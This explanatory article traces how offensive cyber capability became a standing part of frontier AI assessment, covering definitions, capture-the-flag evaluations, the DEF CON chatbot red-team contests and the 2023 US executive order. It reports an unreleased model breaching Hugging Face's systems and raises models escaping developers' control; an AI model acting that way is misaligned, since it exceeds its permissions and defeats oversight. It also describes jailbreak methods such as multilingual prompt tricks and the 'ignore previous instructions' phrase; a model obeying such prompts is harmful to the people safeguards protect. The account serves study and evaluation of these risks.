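# How Offensive Cyber Capability Became a Standing Part of Frontier AI Assessment

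## What offensive cyber capability is and how a model is assessed for it

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems without the owner's permission, or to help a person do so. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure it in their frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. Developers use the results in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which they name the dangerous capabilities they test for and say what they will do if a model has them. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards.

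### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes weak security procedures and internal controls in the term, as well as programming mistakes. A factory-set password that nobody changed is a vulnerability, and so is a help desk that resets accounts for any caller who sounds plausible.

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills, and a model can have one without the other. Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for hacking ability, adds a third skill in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*: recognising that a machine runs software with a known vulnerability. The model does this by matching the software to known vulnerabilities, so it does not need to discover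 a new one.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* similarly defines it as an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw, but the term is often used more loosely. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists three competing meanings of "zero-day vulnerability". Under one of them, a flaw counts if it becomes public before a fix is available, even if the maker has known about it for months. TechTarget's entry on *zero-day vulnerability* explains that once a flaw is public, people call it an n-day or one-day. Attackers can still use it against systems whose owners haven't installed the patch.

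The loose meaning of "zero-day" matters for AI policy because developers write the term into their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compared its members' frameworks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found that nearly every company treats discovering zero-days as a major marker.

### From reconnaissance to the attacker's goal

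A working exploit is seldom enough to get an attacker what he wants. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), divided an intrusion into seven stages, drawing on spying campaigns that they had studied at the arms maker Lockheed Martin:

1. Reconnaissance: the attackers choose a target and collect names, addresses and technical details, often from public websites.
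2. Weaponization: they join an exploit to a remote-access program and hide both in something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: they get it to the target by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: their code runs on the victim's machine, through a software flaw or because the user let it.
5. Installation: the code leaves a back door, so that access lasts.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts the attackers' server, and a human operator can now work inside the network.
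7. Actions on objectives: the operator steals data, alters or destroys it, or uses the machine as a step towards another one.

The three wrote for defenders, and their main point was that a defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any one stage, because the attacker has to get through all of them. An intruder with a zero-day still fails if he sends it from a server the defender already blocks.

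An AI model that writes excellent exploits may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. But a model that is mediocre at six of the seven stages could help attackers a great deal if it is good at the one that used to hold them up. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calls such a stage a bottleneck and argues that evaluators should measure how far a model reduces the time, effort and expertise needed to get through it. The paper reports that evaluators had mostly tested exploitation and often overlooked reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access. Evaluators who want a finer division than the seven stages often use MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, which catalogues attackers' methods under 14 goals, such as gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine.

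### Knowledge, uplift and autonomy

"Good at hacking" can mean three things, and a framework may set its threshold on any of them.

Multiple-choice questions can easily test a model's knowledge of hacking, but that knowledge is weak evidence of danger because much of it is in textbooks. Irregular deliberately leaves it out of its scheme and measures practical skill instead.

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the tools available without it. It depends on the attacker as well as the model, since an explanation that greatly improves a novice's chances may save an expert only ten minutes. Rodriguez and colleagues divide uplift into capability uplift, where more people become able to mount sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous.

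In an autonomous attack, the model plans and carries out the operation itself. Human skill and working hours no longer limit the attacker, and copies of the model could work on many targets at once.

The thresholds the Frontier Model Forum collected in February 2026 mix the last two. For firms with several levels, the table gives the ones most relevant here.

| Developer | What the model must be able to do | Uplift or autonomy |
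|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Either |
| Google | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Uplift |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, or find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Autonomy |
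| Microsoft ("High") | Give a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Uplift |
| OpenAI ("High") | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Mostly autonomy |

None of these firms gives a numerical threshold for "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their judgement. It also points out that the frameworks mostly concern novices and generally do not discuss what state hacking groups, which could do the most harm, might gain. The wording will probably change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

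### How an assessment runs

An assessment begins with a threat model, which sets out who might attack what, how, and with what result. The Forum describes companies starting from the worst outcomes, using past disasters such as the NotPetya malware as a guide, and working back to the steps where a model would help an attacker most. Rodriguez and colleagues instead started by analysing over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then drew up seven typical patterns of attack and asked experts what resources an attacker needs for each stage.

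The evaluators then choose tasks. Some are knowledge questions. Others are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), hacking exercises in which the player must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately flawed system. A cyber range is a simulated network, larger than a CTF, in which the model must chain many steps across several machines. In red-teaming, security experts probe the model by hand. In a controlled trial, some people get the model and others get only ordinary tools such as search engines, and the evaluators compare how they do.

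Only controlled trials measure uplift directly, and they are rare. The Forum lists about forty public cyber evaluations, two of which include an uplift study, though it says the list is not comprehensive. So developers often define the danger as help to a human attacker, but test the model alone and infer how much it would help one.

In a beginner's CTF, the evaluators might put a small practice website on an isolated machine. One page is for the administrator only, and it holds the flag, a string of random characters. Elsewhere on the site, the task's author has left a note containing a password, in text that a browser receives but does not display. The model gets the site's address, the goal and the format of the flag. It can act only by writing commands. A surrounding program (the "scaffold") runs each command and returns the output as text, and the model then chooses its next command.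 It fetches the front page, finds the note in the undisplayed text, logs in with the password and opens the administrator's page. Then it submits the string, and a script checks whether it matches the flag. The note is the vulnerability, but it is not a zero-day because the author planted it. The sequence of steps is the exploit.

This exercise leaves out most of an intrusion. The model did not have to choose a target, stay hidden or work out whether there was anything to find. Cyber ranges are somewhat more realistic, though the Forum notes that they also tend to lack defenders who respond to the attack. Another problem is that a model's training data may include published solutions.

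Scores also depend on the tools evaluators provide. Evaluators usually want to measure the most a model can do, so they supply a command line, hacking software and a carefully built scaffold. They often test a version without safety measures, since a refusal would otherwise look like inability. Developers do this in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Even a generous set-up can miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes its test results as a lower bound because longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more.

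Developers have no formula for turning scores into a verdict. The Forum advises them to weigh several kinds of evidence together and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. OpenAI, for example, used several tests to assess Astra under a framework with two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit writing. The company worried that the material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system with no planted flaws, and it found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.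 It had rated the preceding model below Critical because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, that model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

The assessment result determines which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, scan inputs and outputs with classifiers, and monitor accounts for patterns of abuse. For Astra, OpenAI also had to guard against the model taking unauthorised action without a malicious user, so it encrypted the stored versions of the model and monitored how staff used it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,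 from November 2026, extends the same layered approach from research through internal use to release.

Refusal is an awkward tool here because hacking skill is dual use: it serves both defence and attack. A software maintainer and a thief can ask a model to find the same flaw in exactly the same words. Some developers have responded with trusted access, which reserves a model's strongest cyber abilities for vetted users, usually defenders. The Forum sees problems with this too, because applicants can fake credentials and small organisations may be unable to meet the vetting requirements.

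### A standing domain

Here, a risk domain is "standing" if it recurs in developers' safety frameworks, in government testing and in law, and if developers measure it again for each new leading model. Cyber meets all four conditions. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, using CTFs and a cyber range. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act both cover cyberattack, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices align with both. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning and evaluating as though every new model might reach High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

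A developer can drop a category from its list. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. By April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion.

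Several things may explain why cyber became a standing part of frontier assessment and stayed one, even though some critics doubt that it belongs among catastrophic risks. It is easy to measure, because a model either finds a flag or doesn't. Security and intelligence agencies, which worried about cyberattack long before chatbots existed, took an interest. Developers have recorded hackers misusing their models, and lawmakers have written cyberattack into legal texts that companies must comply with. The same tests can also show customers that a model is good at defending software. Finally, a model that can break into other people's systems may also be able to escape from its developer's.

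## Hacking contests and the 2023 DEF CON test of chatbots

The capture-the-flag (CTF) task is much older than the models that developers now test with it. CTF Wiki, an online guide for players, traces the game to 1996 and the fourth DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas. Early contests had no clear rules or purpose-built platform. Each team brought its own target, defended it and attacked the other teams' targets. *The Order of the Overflow*, the successful bid by Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe to run the DEF CON contest from 2018, credits the contest with most of the features CTFs have now, including the board of separate challenges, the qualifying round and the scoring rules.

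Most CTFs take one of two forms. In a Jeopardy-style contest, named after the television quiz, every team gets the same set of separate challenges in categories such as web security and cryptography. *To Play or Not to Play* (2026), a look back at 20 years of CTFs, reports that each category usually has five or more challenges, in increasing order of difficulty. In an attack-defence contest, each team gets an identical machine running about eight flawed services, and has to patch its own services while breaking into those of other teams. Jeopardy-style tasks are easier to score but less realistic, according to *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of how researchers test language models for hacking. The practice website described earlier, which had its password in undisplayed text, is a Jeopardy-style task.

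In capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), a script can check each flag, so organisers can rank very large numbers of strangers without human judges. e-Discovery Team (2023) counted 1,828 teams in DEF CON's 2023 contest. Employers noticed this long ago. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), the NSA, Google and Facebook all ran CTFs to find recruits, and organisers had planned more than 170 contests for 2020. The contests also varied in difficulty. Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe describe a range from PicoCTF, for people who have never heard of a buffer overflow, to DEF CON, for professionals. Anyone could therefore gauge a model's hacking ability by how difficult a contest it could handle.

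The Order of the Overflow, which ran DEF CON's contest from 2018 to 2021, put its past challenges online in a playable archive. Public collections of old challenges provided ready-made tasks for people building tests for language models.

The security community was also used to paying people who found flaws. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes the 2016 round of Pwn2Own, a contest in which the organisers set out a laptop with a fully patched operating system and the newest version of a web browser. A hacker known as Loki broke into it through Chrome, Edge and Safari, using a zero-day each time, and won $145,000. The software makers received the details and issued fixes. Many companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) note in *To Err is AI* that this arrangement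 took decades to build, partly because hackers needed some assurance that they wouldn't be imprisoned for reporting a flaw.

### Programs that attacked and patched one another

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a CTF with no human players. Its aim was defensive, and DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes a search for systems that could find and patch flaws at machine speed, before attackers found them. More than 100 teams entered, and a qualifying round on about 130 unfamiliar programs reduced them to seven.

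The seven finalists' systems competed on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, next door to DEF CON. They ran in racks on a stage, cut off from any outside network, while their builders watched. The contest lasted 96 rounds and took a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. DARPA supplied programs with hidden flaws, all written for the contest so that nobody could have studied them beforehand. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

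Each system had to find the flaws, write exploits and patches for them, and send both to an automatic referee. Brumley, whose company built the winning system, explains that an exploit earned points if it worked against the other teams' copies of a program, patched or not. A patch had to stop attacks without breaking the program or slowing it down much. The referee also gave every team's patches to its opponents, who could copy them or look for a way round them. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) admit that their team put a back door in its patches so that it could break into any rival that copied one.

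The systems relied on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, and on symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would take a program to a given point in its code. None of them used a language model. DARPA had made the job easier than in real life by building an operating system that offered programs only seven basic services, while Linux has more than 300.

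Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, but the ranking is a poor guide to hacking skill. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Mayhem broke down in the middle of the contest, stopped finding new exploits and won because of the lead it had already built. Their own system, Mechanical Phish, exploited more programs than any other, 15 out of 82, but came third because it patched too often, losing defence points with each new patch. When they reran the scoring afterwards, a system that never attacked or patched anything would also have come third. The scoring was automatic and needed no judges, but the results still depended heavily on what the rules rewarded.

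Mayhem then joined the human contest at DEF CON. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, had told the agency's news service (2016) that any result except last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but the team above it scored only 73,368. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

Mechanical Phish was also used there, to assist its builders in the human contest. It monitored how they tested each program and used their inputs as starting points. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the system working this way. In the terms used for frontier models, Mayhem showed weak autonomy and Mechanical Phish seems to have given good hackers considerable uplift, although Shoshitaishvili and colleagues don't compare the result with how the team would have done without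 it.

By 2016 there was an accepted way to score a machine's hacking, and some early results. But Mayhem could look only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to find. It was a specialist's tool, and nobody needed a policy on whether to release it to the public.

### The chatbots at DEF CON 31

Arati Prabhakar returned to Las Vegas in August 2023 to watch hackers try to break chatbots in the Generative Red Team Challenge. She had congratulated the winners in 2016 as DARPA's director, and by 2023 she was running the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

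According to Sven Cattell's account in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the event grew out of a demonstration table at the 2022 conference. Cattell, a mathematician who had founded DEF CON's AI Village, set up some image generators and let people try to make them misbehave. He planned a larger version as a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, which he thought would appeal to a DEF CON crowd. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and hackers began publishing its failures without warning the company first. The developers' lawyers and press officers assumed Cattell's group would do the same. By the end of January 2023, the group had decided to cancel the event.

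Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial run for college students at the SXSW festival in March. The organisers met an official from Prabhakar's office there. The office liked the idea because it matched the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, its principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Once the White House was interested, senior people at the AI companies agreed to take part. The administration announced the event on 4 May, when the president and vice president met some of those companies. Alan Mislove, an official in Prabhakar's office, wrote afterwards that the office had also given technical help with the design. Rumman Chowdhury, later a co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, led the writing of the challenges.

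Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the platform. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. The exact number of messages was 164,208, slightly fewer than the headline states. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, without knowing which company had made which model.

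Contestants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether it earned points. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384, about 42%. Cody Ho, a Stanford student, came first with 510 points and won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

This kind of scoring is much less clear-cut than matching a flag. One challenge was to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another. CyberScoop's report from the room, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, describes a participant who got a model to rank doctors above other professions. The judges couldn't agree on whether that counted.

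The organisers published their full report in 2024. In it, Storchan, Kumar, Chowdhury, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Cattell sorted the challenges into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions for getting a model to do faulty maths, 61% for getting it to describe a place that doesn't exist, and only 20% for getting it to excuse human rights violations. It also reported that more than half of submissions succeeded in the challenges to extract a secret card number or gain administrator rights.

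The best-known tricks did badly. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed all 580 times people tried it. Slipping a false assumption into an ordinary question worked better. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, and the model replied by discussing Qatar's large ore reserves, though Qatar produces no significant amount of iron. The report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concludes that users may accidentally lead a model into error, because people chat with it naturally and mention their preferences or personal details.

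### Tricking a model and testing whether it can hack

Six of the 21 challenges related in some way to security or to getting past a model's safeguards. They made up a little under 40% of the conversations.

| Challenge | What the participant had to get the model to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 |
| Network / information security | Act as a company's systems administrator and give the participant administrator rights | 1,378 |
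| Surveillance | Explain in detail how to watch someone without their knowledge | 1,114 |
| Unknown prompt injection | Give a harmful response to a trick not on the organisers' handout | 678 |
| Known prompt injection | Give a harmful response to a trick already known to work | 643 |
| User security practices | Recommend a bad practice, such as poor password habits | 605 |

Most of the other 15 concerned misinformation, bias, or models making false claims about themselves.

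In all of these challenges, a human attacks the model. In a test of offensive cyber capability, the model attacks a computer system, and the evaluators see whether it gets in. How well a model resists attack therefore reveals very little about how well it can hack. A chatbot that revealed its card number to every participant might be unable to exploit the simplest flaw, and one that never revealed it might be an excellent hacker once its developer turned off the refusals. The surveillance and prompt-injection challenges came closest to testing misuse, since a participant could have asked for spyware, but the instructions required only a harmful answer, not working code.

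Some participants found the contest different from conventional hacking competitions. A security researcher who had competed in capture-the-flag contests for 20 years told CyberScoop that he usually found them easy but had struggled with this one. A former software engineer compared it to social engineering, or talking people into giving up access, and thought it was more like a con than a hack.

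The skills the participants practised become relevant to cyber assessment once a model can hack well. Its developer then relies on refusals and filters to keep criminals from using that ability, and someone has to check whether a clever story gets past them. The 2023 event tested such safeguards but did not try to measure the models' hacking ability.

The DEF CON test also couldn't have shown what any particular model could do, which a safety framework requires. The data analysed in the report didn't show which company's model had produced each answer, and the models weren't comparable. Some companies had sent research versions with little safety training, while others had sent whole products with extra layers of filtering.

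The event helped make "red-teaming", a term from security, common in AI policy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counted eight uses of it in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The contest also introduced many people to the field, though only through 50-minute sessions with a chatbot. Cattell had wanted this from the start, because few people knew both security and machine learning.

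The event's political effect is harder to judge. Mislove credited it with helping to create a norm of continuous outside testing. But leading AI companies had already promised the White House outside security testing before the conference opened, and CyberScoop reports that it took White House pressure to get them to DEF CON. Politicians' interest made the event possible, but the event may have done less to increase that interest. To measure hacking skill, developers and institutes went back to the older capture-the-flag contests.

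### The argument over "red-teaming"

In computer security, a red team is a group of hackers hired to break into an organisation's systems as a real attacker would. At DEF CON in 2023, the term included getting a chatbot to make arithmetic mistakes. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that red-teaming of language models was "super poorly defined". Prabhakar accepted that it differed from red-teaming in cybersecurity because it dealt with how people interact with the technology.

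A year later, researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) returned to DEF CON. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported that, among AI people, "red-teaming" had largely become shorthand for testing a model by typing prompts at it. Most attendees with a security background still took it to mean breaking into networks. CSET considered both kinds of test important, but they need different skills and equipment, and neither can replace the other.

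Cattell became a sharp critic of the term "red team", which his own event had used in its title. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarised a talk in which he argued that many of the new "AI red teamers" were doing brand protection or bias testing, and didn't know that people had been attacking machine-learning systems since at least 2004. He went further in a chapter of DEF CON's first *Hackers' Almanack* called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The *Almanack* came out the week before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025).

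Cattell bases his argument on the difference between evaluations, which check for problems somebody has already thought of, and red-teaming, which is supposed to find new ones. He says that when governments ask developers to red-team a model before release, in practice they get a set of evaluations with a more exciting name. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work on Microsoft's red team. One of their lessons is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking.

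Confusion over what "red-teaming" means causes practical problems in cyber assessment. A developer that says it has red-teamed a model for cyber risk may have tried to get the model to write malware, attacked the servers it runs on, or measured how well it can hack. A good result on one of these tests does not rule out problems on the other two.

Cattell wanted AI companies to adopt the security industry's disclosure system. Companies would state what a model is for and what it must not do, invite outsiders to prove them wrong, pay for good reports, and keep a public record like the one the industry has kept of software vulnerabilities since 1999. This system suits failures that users can run into after release. It seems less suited to hacking ability, because developers need to know about that before release, and because it doesn't contradict the company's statement if the model is meant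 to be good at security work.

### The 2024 redesign

Cattell's first retrospective was mostly positive. He concluded that one event could test many companies' models at once, and many of the problems he wanted to fix were with the technical infrastructure. The conference network had overwhelmed the platform on the first morning, and the repair left participants' passwords in the security logs until staff deleted them. He also advised future organisers to limit the length of conversations on the easier challenges so that people would try more approaches.

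The second event, in August 2024, targeted only OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to catch harmful requests. Participants tried to disprove the claims in the model card, the document in which a developer says what a model should and shouldn't do. A single bad answer no longer proved much, because a language model's output is partly random and some failures are bound to happen. To show what the organisers called a flaw, a participant needed evidence that the model systematically broke its stated limits.

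McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the event, count 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in bounties. (The *Almanack* gives $7,850, shared among 48 people.) They report that hackers' habits suited the task badly. Most submissions were still attempts to get round the safeguards, and most of those were returned at the first stage of review because they showed a single failure rather than a pattern. During the first day the judges added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts to keep morale up. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. By that evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and would accept only proof of a general failure, which earned $500. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks, but he learned to write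 the longer reports and left with $2,350.

The judges also discovered their own mistake. They had set up WildGuard to prompt OLMo to reconsider harmful requests instead of blocking them outright, which made the jailbreaks easier.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET won the prize for the best single submission. His early attempts resembled those of 2023. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls getting instructions for a poison attack out of OLMo by asking in Japanese for a Python program with the answer in Korean. His winning entry was less dramatic but more useful. It showed that OLMo would summarise laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". The judges told him to come back with 20 different prompts and statistics for each. After he did, the Allen Institute changed the model card to warn users against relying on OLMo for professional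 advice.

The redesign answered the complaint about rigour, but the event still didn't test hacking ability. However, Cattell says that some participants wrote better tests of the distinction between ordinary and malicious code than any then available. Later public contests also focused on whether people could make models misbehave, not on whether models could hack. Gray Swan (2025), a company that ran one with AISI, reported 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, far more than in the 2023 event. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, has held two rounds of a multilingual version. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a separate event at DEF CON in 2024, tested whether AI could find and fix vulnerabilities.

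## Cyberattack in the US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than three months after the chatbot contest at DEF CON. An executive order instructs federal agencies using only powers the president already has, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order was 36 pages long and covered subjects including immigration and civil rights. Several clauses concerned AI and cyberattack, and for these he could use both a law on defence production and a national emergency declared eight years earlier.

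### Hacking in the definition of a "dual-use" model

The order's main reporting duties applied to companies building "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learned from broad data and work in many contexts. Such a model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. "Dual-use" therefore has a wider meaning here than serving both attack and defence. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

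- It makes it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- It evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Evaluators can test the cyber example more directly than the weapons one because they can let a model finish breaking into a test system but can't let a non-expert finish building a weapon. But the executive order didn't specify how "powerful" an operation had to be or how many targets made a "wide range", so its definition is about as vague as developers' own thresholds.

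A model counts as dual-use even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous ability, such as training it to refuse hacking requests.

### Reports on what a model could hack

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in red-team tests. The order directed NIST to write guidance on such tests. Until then, companies had to include any results they had on four subjects: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits, the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication.

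Section 4.2(a) required developers to disclose results only from testing "that the company has conducted". It did not require them to run these tests, so a developer that had never measured its model's hacking ability had no results to report.

The order also repeated the confusion about red-teaming that had surrounded the DEF CON contest. Section 3(d) defines red-teaming as looking for flaws in an AI system, such as discriminatory answers or a risk of misuse, but the order also used the term for tests of exploit-writing in its reporting list.

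Nobody could know before training whether a model would meet the definition, so the order temporarily used the amount of training computation instead. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The order set no lower threshold for cyber models, so under the interim rule companies would not have had to report a small model built specially for hacking.

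The legal power to require reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It expected arms makers and suppliers of security software to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. The bureau said it would collect the results on vulnerabilities and exploits to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models.

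Section 4.1(a) separately directed NIST to launch work on guidance and benchmarks for measuring harmful capabilities. It named cybersecurity and biosecurity as example areas.

### The emergency declared in 2015

Section 4.2(c) used a different legal power, which applied only to cyberattacks. On 1 April 2015 President Obama had declared a national emergency over serious cyberattacks from abroad. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, such a declaration lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners without a new law from Congress. Obama used this power to freeze hackers' assets.

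President Trump extended the emergency to cloud computing on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers abroad were renting American servers for an attack and then quickly moving to new ones, which made them hard to trace. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, some of which warned that capable hackers would evade an identity check. It had not yet proposed the regulations when Biden signed the AI order two years later.

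Biden added AI to this unfinished project. Under section 4.2(c), the department had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with abilities "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign firms that resold American computing power would have to report their customers too, and section 4.2(d) required them to verify those customers' identities. In *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, Biden (2023) notified Congress that he was using emergency powers for sections 4.2(c) to 4.2(e), the only parts of the order that depended on those powers.

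Although these clauses were about hacking, the temporary test for a covered model was based on computing power. A model counted if its training needed more than 10^26 operations on a single data centre's cluster capable, in theory, of 10^20 operations a second. Such training would take at least about eleven and a half days. A model that had learned only to translate text would have qualified if it was big enough.

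The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the AI reports with Trump's identity checks. It appeared on 29 January 2024, one day after the order's deadline. The law firm Morrison Foerster objected in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large AI model and left the commerce secretary to decide the actual limits later. The administration could therefore use the cyber emergency to justify monitoring foreigners who trained large models in general, because nearly any such model might help a hacker with something.

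### AI to find the government's own flaws

The order also treated AI's hacking skill as useful for protecting government systems. Section 4.3(b) told the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to each run a pilot project using AI, such as large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in important government software and networks. Defense would cover national security systems and Homeland Security the others. The departments had 180 days, until late April 2024, to complete the pilots and another three months to report what they had found and fixed.

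The same administration was therefore asking developers to report a model's skill at finding flaws as a danger and asking two departments to use that skill. The government's interest in using it predated chatbots by years, as DARPA had sought machines that could find flaws in its 2016 contest.

Other clauses treated AI mainly as a threat to study. Regulators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, had to assess each year how AI might make it more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Treasury had to publish advice for banks on cyber risks from AI. Section 4.7 called for guidelines on whether releasing government data might help someone build "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" or weapons of mass destruction, but the order required agencies to address only the weapons risks when they reviewed their data. The order gave more attention to biological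 and other unconventional weapons, which had their own section, with a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and a plan for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

### How persuasion fared

The order's opening paragraph lists disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use, but section 3(k) does not include persuasion in its examples of dangers. The words "such as" show that those examples are not exhaustive, so a very persuasive model might still have met the definition if it posed a serious enough risk to security.

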